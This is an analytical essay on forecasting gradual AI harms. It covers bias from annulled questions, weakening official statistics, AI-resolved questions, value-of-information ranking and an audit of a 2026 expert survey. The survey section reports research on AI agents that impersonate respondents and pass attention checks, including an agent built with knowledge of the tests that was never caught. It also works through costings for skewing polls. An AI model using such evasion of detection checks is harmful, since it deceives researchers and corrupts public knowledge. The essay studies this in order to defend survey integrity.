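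The same designs work for companies. To test whether AI concentrates industries outside the AI sector, an organizer can compare how much the HHI has risen in industries that adopted AI early and in those that adopted it late, after subtracting the earlier trend. The markets for AI chips, models and computing power have no comparison group, because they would hardly exist without AI.

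## When the harm damages the data and the judges

Resolution criteria for gradual harms usually end with a clause that annuls the question if its source disappears. This is fair if the source disappears for reasons unrelated to the harm. But a government that no longer answers to its legislature is also well placed to silence the experts who rate it for V-Dem, so an honest record becomes less likely as the harm gets worse.

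### What selective annulment does to a forecast

Suppose a harm has a 20% chance of occurring by the deadline. If it occurs, there is a 50% chance that administrators will have to annul the question, because its data source has shut down or nobody trusts it. If the harm doesn't occur, the chance of annulment is 5%.

| | Harm occurs | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question resolves | 10% | 76% | 86% |
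| Administrators annul it | 10% | 4% | 14% |

Harm appears in 10 of every 86 questions that resolve, or 11.6%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% will therefore get her best expected score by reporting 11.6%. Her expected Brier score on the resolved questions would be 0.103, compared with 0.110 if she reported 20%. The scoring rule is still proper, but it now rewards an honest estimate of how likely the harm is if the question resolves, rather than how likely it is overall.

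If the harm led to annulment 90% of the time, the best probability to report would be 2.6%. Randomly choosing which questions to score doesn't create this bias.

Readers who knew both annulment rates could recover the 20% by dividing the odds of the published forecast by 0.50 / 0.95, but nobody knows these rates in advance. Annulments are also evidence of harm. In this example, harm occurred in 10 of the 14 annulled cases, so learning of an annulment should raise a reader's probability of harm from 20% to 71%.

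Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found a similar selection effect in tests that ask AI systems to forecast past events. One example is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was no. They recommend using only questions for which testers could have verified every possible answer. A question about a gradual harm fails that standard if the harm would destroy the source used to resolve the question.

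### Official statistics

On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's latest report had shown weak job growth and sharply reduced its estimates for the two previous months. Trump accused her of manipulating the figures but gave no evidence. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports no sign of manipulation since then either. In August 2026, hours before the Senate confirmed McEntarfer's successor by 51 votes to 47, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those before her dismissal.

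Former officials are also looking for tampering. Erica Groshen, who led the bureau from 2013 to 2017, told Straight Arrow that her group knew what to look for and had seen no evidence of tampering (*Trump claims US economic data is 'rigged'*).

In this case, a bad figure led to pressure on the people who produced it, which is how selective annulment could begin. The pressure has not led to a false or missing figure. But a question with a 2036 deadline also depends on future commissioners and their staff. Mutikani reports that more than a third of the bureau's senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026. Groshen fears that a plan to strip about 50,000 federal employees of job protections will extend to statisticians. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, reports that the Census Bureau, which conducts the household survey behind the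 unemployment rate, has also lost many staff.

The government shutdown of October 1 to November 12, 2025, left a gap in the labor data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that nobody collected household data for October, then or later, so there is no unemployment rate for that month and no household estimate for the fourth quarter. Employers could still report their October payrolls from their records. The average for 2025 covers 11 months, and the bureau warns that it isn't strictly comparable with other years. A question about the October rate would have to be annulled, while one about the yearly average could resolve on incomplete data without anyone noticing.

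McEntarfer herself wrote of the gap, "No conspiracy here, folks," according to Fortune (2025). The shutdown would have stopped the survey whether unemployment was high or low, so forecasters lost their scores, but it gave them little reason to skew their forecasts.

Falling response rates damage the data more slowly. Ten years ago, nearly nine in ten American households agreed to take part in the survey, but now fewer than seven in ten do, according to Hindustan Times' *Bad government statistics can cost the economy billions*. The response rate reached a record low of 64.0% in November 2025. Partly for that reason, a change in the unemployment rate had to reach 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, up from 0.21 in September.

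Low survey response can also hide a harm. Suppose true unemployment is 8%, and 70% of employed people answer the survey but only 50% of unemployed people do. The measured rate is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.644), or 5.8%. Statisticians correct for differences in age, sex and other known characteristics, but they can't fully correct for a reluctance to respond that comes from losing a job.

The dismissal, the shutdown and the long fall in response rates show how a national statistic can weaken for reasons other than AI. An AI harm could weaken it further.

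### Surveys that AI can answer

AI can damage surveys directly. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers online surveys as an invented person. It keeps its answers consistent with that person's age, income and politics, and makes plausible typing mistakes. It failed ten of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which survey companies use to catch careless or automated respondents. One question asked humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first five digits of pi, and the program always typed 17.

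Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the final week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average sample of about 1,600. Between 10 and 52 fake answers per poll would have changed which candidate was ahead.

Westwood showed that a program can complete a survey, but not that such programs are common among paid respondents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that a program would also have to build a believable account history and pass a platform's identity and device checks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, a survey platform, but their distinction between completing a survey and getting onto a platform is still fair.

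Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to estimate how often AI agents answer online surveys. They gave a survey containing 12 AI detection tests to 211 people in person, to AI agents and to respondents on seven online platforms. Of the people surveyed in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among respondents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

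These figures can include people as well as AI agents, because a person who pastes in an answer can also fail. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes earlier research by Litman, which found that many apparent bots were people abroad who filled in surveys for money and spoke little English.

The tests caught every agent whose designers didn't know what the tests were. An agent whose designer knew all of them was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring, and it should be when people cheat for the payment. It is less reassuring when someone wants to change the result, because 52 fake answers at that price would cost $324. That person would also need accounts that the platform accepted and selected.

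AI agents that answer a survey could hide the damage to public knowledge that the survey is meant to detect. Suppose people's average score for telling true claims from false ones falls from 40 points to 35 between two surveys. In the second, 8% of respondents are AI agents that judge every claim correctly and score 100. The overall average is 0.92 × 35 + 0.08 × 100 = 40.2, so the survey shows no decline. Agents that imitate human mistakes would hide less of the decline.

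At least one real survey seems to have been overwhelmed by AI-generated responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a questionnaire that received 32 responses in its first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

### Frightened experts and machine-made news

An expert who lives in the country she rates may soften her ratings if she fears losing her job or her freedom. V-Dem's model could make this worse because it discounts experts who contradict their colleagues. If five of seven experts become frightened and raise their scores, the model may treat the two honest ones as unreliable. Publishing judges' written reasons could also help a government identify who wrote them.

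This is an argument about incentives, not a documented effect of AI. AI would make it worse if it made surveillance of academics cheaper.

Errors in news reports can affect any question that resolves on "credible sources". If AI systems rewrite one mistaken article for fifty websites, a resolver who counts reports will count the same error fifty times. Page dates can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 14, 2024, that highlighted a Nobel Prize announced that October. They blame unreliable dates partly on publishers who update pages without changing the date, which happens with or without AI. The spread of AI-written articles is well documented, but that doesn't show they have caused any forecasting question to resolve wrongly.

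If nobody reports an event, a resolver will usually decide that it didn't happen. That works for a war but not for a quiet change in how a welfare office handles appeals.

### AI systems as question writers and resolvers

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions in autumn 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each answer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 joined them when they disagreed, which happened on 131 questions.

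An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors in the AI resolutions. In two cases the agents had swapped yes and no, and in the other two they had answered a question they should have annulled. The expert thought three of the 100 needed annulling because data were missing. The government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one. For the other two, the AI question writer had named sources that didn't publish the required figures.

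An error rate of about 4% is good for such a cheap method. But half of the errors involved missing data, the situation most likely to arise if a harm damages the data source. The Gemini agents on their own would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, and Claude made all five annulments. If the expert's 3% annulment rate applied to the whole set, about 45 questions should have been annulled.

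In the 20% example, a resolver that recorded a no whenever the source had disappeared would find harm in 10% of all questions. The best forecast would be about as low as before, and there would be no annulments to alert anyone.

Using several agents helps less if they make the same mistakes. Two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while either of them disagreed with a differently instructed copy on 100 or more. Gemini 3 Pro also had the best forecasting score of the models tested, 0.134 compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. If a model misreads a question the same way when it forecasts and when it resolves, it gets credit for the mistake, and a few such cases could matter when the gap between scores is that small.

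AI agents made these errors, but the errors were ordinary mistakes on questions about subjects such as regulation and hurricanes, and nobody had tried to deceive the agents.

### Defences and their costs

**Several independent sources and a named fallback** reduce the bias. Suppose the criteria name a second source that would still be available in 60% of the cases where the first one fails. The chance of annulment falls from 50% to 20% if the harm occurs and from 5% to 2% if it doesn't, so the best forecast rises from 11.6% to 17%. The sources need to be vulnerable to different events. A private company's payroll records could cover a month lost to a government shutdown, while a second government survey might stop too. The fallback may measure something slightly different, so the question writer has to set a separate threshold for it and specify exactly when it applies.

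Saving data when it is published protects against later changes. Paleka and colleagues note that Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer contain the original figures. Archives can also show what a website displayed on the deadline. In Bosse and colleagues' test, Claude sometimes used old snapshots of a government page, while Gemini relied on the current version. Archiving is inexpensive, but it can't replace data that nobody collected, such as the October 2025 household survey.

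A source is more likely to last until an earlier deadline. If it has a 5% chance of failing each year, it has an 86% chance of surviving three years and a 60% chance of surviving ten. An organizer can therefore ask the same question for 2029, 2032 and 2036. The early questions take up forecasters' time, and they are weaker evidence about the final outcome because they may resolve before much harm has built up.

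Human checks take longer. Resolving a question by hand took an average of 13 minutes in Bosse and colleagues' test, so checking a sample of 100 would take about 22 hours and checking all 1,499 about 325. Checking only the 131 disputed questions would take about 28 hours, but would miss any mistakes that all the agents shared. The equivalent for surveys is interviewing people in person. *Public opinion trends in American society* points to two long-running US surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey, whose face-to-face interviews make AI respondents virtually impossible. Such interviews are slower and more expensive than online panels, so organizers could run a small face-to-face sample alongside a larger online one.

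Judges spread across several countries are harder for one government to intimidate. Those abroad may know less about daily life in the country they are judging, and some may have relatives there whom the government could threaten. A panel with three local judges and six abroad would keep some local knowledge while placing most of the votes outside the country.

The organizer can also treat the loss of the source as an outcome that forecasters predict and get scored on:

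> How will V-Dem's index of legislative constraints in the named country change between 2025 and 2035? The possible outcomes are "falls by at least 0.05", "does not fall by at least 0.05" and "no reliable score". Administrators choose "no reliable score" if V-Dem has not published a 2035 score by the end of 2037, or if at least five of nine judges conclude that threats to experts made the score unreliable.

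With the probabilities in the first example, an honest forecaster would give these outcomes 10%, 76% and 14%. She would no longer gain by ignoring cases where the source fails, and readers would see from the 14% that it might fail. But they still wouldn't know how much of that 14% she associated with harm. The organizer would have to ask her separately and could not score her answer.

Counting every lost source as a yes would be simpler and would produce a forecast of 24%, which is closer to the true 20% than 11.6% is. But a question about unemployment in October 2025 would then have resolved yes because a budget dispute interrupted data collection.

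## Checking whether a question set leaves gradual harms out

When organizers annul a question, there is still a record that somebody asked it. If they leave out a harm because they can't write resolution criteria for it, readers may never notice that it is missing. This is an example of streetlight bias, the habit of asking what is easy to resolve instead of what matters most. The name comes from a joke about a man who loses his keys in the dark but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there.

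A question set may have no questions on gradual harms because its organizers think those harms unlikely or have covered them elsewhere, so the absence doesn't prove bias. Better evidence would be that the organizers left out a topic they cared about because they couldn't resolve questions on it.

### Leaving out what is hard to resolve

This happened when the Forecasting Research Institute prepared a 2023 project on AI risk. Its researchers wanted to define "existential catastrophe" much as the philosopher Toby Ord does, to include an inescapable dystopia and any other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviewing experts and drafting several versions, they still had no satisfactory criteria for either, so they kept only extinction and unrecoverable collapse. That definition excludes a rich, populous world whose people have permanently lost control, though the advisers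 who worried about AI thought it covered enough.

Forecasting tournaments avoid slow change for a different reason. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* how a US intelligence research agency chose questions for the tournaments that first identified superforecasters. Experts picked questions that they judged 10% to 90% likely to resolve yes, because very easy or very hard questions don't reveal who is skilled. The questions also had to resolve soon, so that forecasters got quick feedback.

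A gradual harm has trouble passing both tests. McCaslin and colleagues note that the average question in a later competition, run by the company Good Judgment, stayed open for 214 days. If labor's share of output fell by half a point a year, it would fall by only about 0.3 points in that time. A full-point fall before the question closed would be too unlikely to ask about, and a ten-year question would take too long to resolve. The intelligence agency chose its tournament questions to measure and improve forecasting skill, so they are a poor guide to which risks matter.

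### The Conditional Trees study

McCaslin and colleagues tried choosing questions by how much the answers would change people's minds. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. The interviewees then named events, typically by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions, and the Institute's writers turned the ideas into 75 questions.

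Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question. The researchers chose most of a shortlist using these ratings and those of colleagues standing in for worried experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions due between 2040 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10).

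### Computing the value of information

A question's value of information is how far learning its answer would be expected to move a forecaster's view on a larger question. Call the larger question U and the short-term question c. The forecaster gives three probabilities: P(U), P(c), and P(U | c), which is the chance of U if c resolves yes. The chance of U if c resolves no follows from these:

P(U | not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)) / (1 − P(c))

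The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a probability has moved from p to q:

D(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The value of information is the average movement, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

This is how much the forecaster should expect her logarithmic score on U to improve from learning the answer to c. To compare forecasters with different starting views, McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the expected improvement from learning the answer to U itself, which is −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], where p = P(U).

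One superforecaster gave these answers on the administrative disempowerment question:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction, P(U) | 0.1% |
| Chance that the question resolves yes, P(c) | 0.5% |
| Chance of extinction if it does | 10% |
| Chance of extinction if it doesn't | 0.05% |
| Movement after a yes | 0.367 |
| Movement after a no | 0.00015 |
| Value of information: 0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 | 0.0020 |
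| Greatest possible value | 0.0079 |
| Share of the greatest possible value | 25% |

A question with a 0.5% chance of resolving yes can score this highly because this forecaster put the risk of extinction at 10% if it did, which accounts for half of their total extinction risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, out of 0.1%).

That answer put the question at the top of the 2030 list. The eight superforecasters averaged 3.55% of the maximum, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. Dropping that answer alone would cut the ninefold advantage to roughly sixfold. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers because one outlier in a small group may represent a real faction, but they caution against putting much weight on the ratings of individual questions.

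The comparison also favored the interview questions. Most of them were shortlisted because they had scored well in the quick round, partly with the same eight superforecasters, while the platform questions were chosen for popularity.

### What the extinction target leaves out

One question asked whether any of three dramatic changes would happen by 2050: a fall in US charitable giving, a rise in corruption in the US or Europe, or a spread of autocracy worldwide. Superforecasters gave it 0.26% of the maximum, and experts gave it 0.25%, the lowest of the six questions they rated for 2040–2070. This shows that they thought failing institutions would reveal little about extinction, but they may still have thought such failures important.

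A different larger question could reverse the result. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that most people permanently lose political influence by 2100. She thinks the failing-institutions question has a 30% chance of resolving yes, and that a yes would raise her estimate for the larger question from 20% to 40%. The same formula gives about 10% of the maximum. Organizers who care about gradual harms should therefore choose a larger question that includes them before they rank questions.

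The study's count of topics is ambiguous evidence of streetlight bias. Questions about concrete AI harms made up 25 of the 75 interview questions (33%) and 27 of the 265 platform questions (10%). But that category includes disasters, and many gradual harms would fall under social, political and economic questions, which made up 39% of interview questions and 49% of platform questions.

Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events rather than likelier, duller ones, and the researchers think their interview technique may have encouraged this. Experts can therefore miss gradual harms even when someone else will write the resolution criteria.

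### Two camps and a 5% crux

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration in which 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's moved from 25% to 20%.

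The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would narrow the gap between the groups' forecasts. One of the best was expected to narrow it by about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, or roughly 5%. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, which forecasters often discuss, did poorly on this measure. A question about jobs can still be worth asking because jobs matter in themselves.

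The groups agreed much more about a wider set of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. Both the time span and the list of harms had changed, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed to the agreement. The skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. That is a disagreement about gradual disempowerment as much as about extinction, and a question set limited to sudden catastrophes would miss it.

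Gradual harms may also provoke less reaction. Concerned participants said they would worry less about extinction after a series of escalating AI disasters, mostly because they expected society to respond. But the experts in Conditional Trees would worry more after mass administrative exclusion. Replying to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that such exclusion might not prompt the same response, but cautioned that only four to six experts had rated each question.

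### How to audit a question set

An audit compares the questions in a set with the harms it ought to cover.

1. **List the harms** before looking at the questions. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) offers a useful structure. It breaks a broad issue into drivers, which are the factors that influence it, then into signals of how each driver is changing, and finally into forecasting questions. A driver with no question under it is a gap. The list should include harms that nobody yet knows how to resolve.
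2. **Sort the questions** by harm and by design. The auditor records whether each one asks about an event, a state, a rate or a yearly quantity, and whether a panel or a published figure settles it. Two people should sort separately and compare results, because some questions fit more than one category.
3. **Compare coverage with judged importance.** The importance ratings should come from people who didn't write the questions. Coverage need not be proportional, but a harm that many experts rank highly should have at least one question.
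4. **Add the missing questions**, using whichever design suits the harm. If none works, the organizer should publish the harm with "no question" beside it, so that readers don't mistake silence for low risk.

### Auditing the 2026 survey of major AI risks

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel on major AI risks in May and June 2026. Its published summary covers six topics.

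| Topic | Type | Median expert forecast | Gradual harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | Event | 62% by 2050 | No |
| An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Event | By 2100, 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress | No |
| A catastrophe of that size from any cause | Event | By 2100, 15% with rapid progress | No |
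| The US, UK or EU restricts the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds | Event | 50% by 2030 | No |
| Authoritarian states among the ten largest economies | State | About the same number in 2040 as now | Yes |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | Yearly quantity | In 2031, $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress | Yes |

Four of the six topics are events, one is a state and one is a yearly quantity. Two of them, cybercrime and concentrated power, concern gradual harms. Cybercrime counts because its losses build up across many victims without a single marking event. Of the five harms that worry people most in this area (disempowerment, weaker oversight, labor displacement, damage to public knowledge and concentrated power), only concentrated power has a question.

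Both gradual topics had data published yearly, by the FBI for cybercrime and by the Economist Intelligence Unit for democracy scores. Streetlight bias would produce this pattern, but the survey was about major risks, which explains some of its emphasis on catastrophes. Other recent surveys of the same panel covered the economic effects of AI and AI research and development, so the lack of labor questions in this survey is not a gap in the whole program.

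An auditor can use *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to see how important experts consider each risk. In the study, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, and they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports how many experts placed each risk among their top three concerns.

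| Concern | Experts who put it in their top three | Survey topics that address it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 1 (cybercrime losses) |
| Power centralization | 23.5% | 1 (authoritarian states) |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | 0 |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | 0 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.6% | 1 (release restrictions, indirectly) |

With 272 experts, each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, so the order means little. The clearest finding is the two zeros, which both concern public knowledge. At least 22% of the experts put one or the other in their top three. MIT FutureTech's severity scale for the study puts a global breakdown of truth and trust at the same level as more than a million deaths.

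According to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*, the study's experts also gave an 11% chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment by 2030, even with practical safeguards. All these ratings are opinions about the future. They are good enough to identify a missing subject but too rough to decide how many questions each subject deserves.

The Institute could fill the gaps by adding a question on whether people can still tell true claims from false ones and another on how many planted errors human reviewers catch. The set would then have eight topics, four of them gradual. Both additions need someone to pay for a repeated test, which is a likely reason such questions are rare.

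Forecasts are taking less human effort to produce, though not necessarily to test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses several AI models to update its risk forecasts every week, so adding a topic takes no extra human forecasting time. Its stated focus is "catastrophic risk events", but one of its categories is "other AI-related harms". Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of questions.

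### The case for narrow questions

Tetlock and colleagues argue that predicting small events well is valuable in itself and can give early warning of large ones. They were replying to Nassim Taleb and others, who had dismissed forecasting tournaments as useless for extreme risks. Because the tournament questions resolved clearly, Tetlock and colleagues could show that, on more than 400 questions over four years, their forecasters' average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of competitors, including intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

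They also argue that people who refuse to estimate probabilities still estimate them tacitly when they decide which worst-case stories to take seriously. People do this with gradual harms too. A writer who warns that society is "losing control" without saying what would count as evidence can't be proved wrong.

Vague questions also make it harder to identify good forecasters. Suppose one forecaster always gives 90% to what really happens and another gives 60%. If every question resolves correctly, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.16. If one question in five resolves the wrong way because the judges misread loose criteria, the scores become 0.17 and 0.20. The gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03, and telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 250 questions.

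Narrow criteria have a drawback too, because they can exclude relevant events. On June 12, two days after the 2026 survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute decided that this didn't count as restricting a release, because the models were already out. The criteria settled the matter without a dispute, but a forecaster who had expected governments to intervene got no credit.

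Narrow questions are therefore easiest to defend when the aim is to find out who forecasts well. This defense is weaker as a reason to leave a harm out, since organizers can score people on narrow questions and also ask the best of them about slow harms. It is uncertain whether skill on narrow questions carries over to slow ones. McCaslin and colleagues note that most studies of forecasting accuracy cover two years or less. They also cite Tetlock's research on slow-moving trends in world politics, which found that experts were much less accurate forecasting 25 years ahead than two years ahead, but still beat a simple extrapolation from past rates on some kinds of question.
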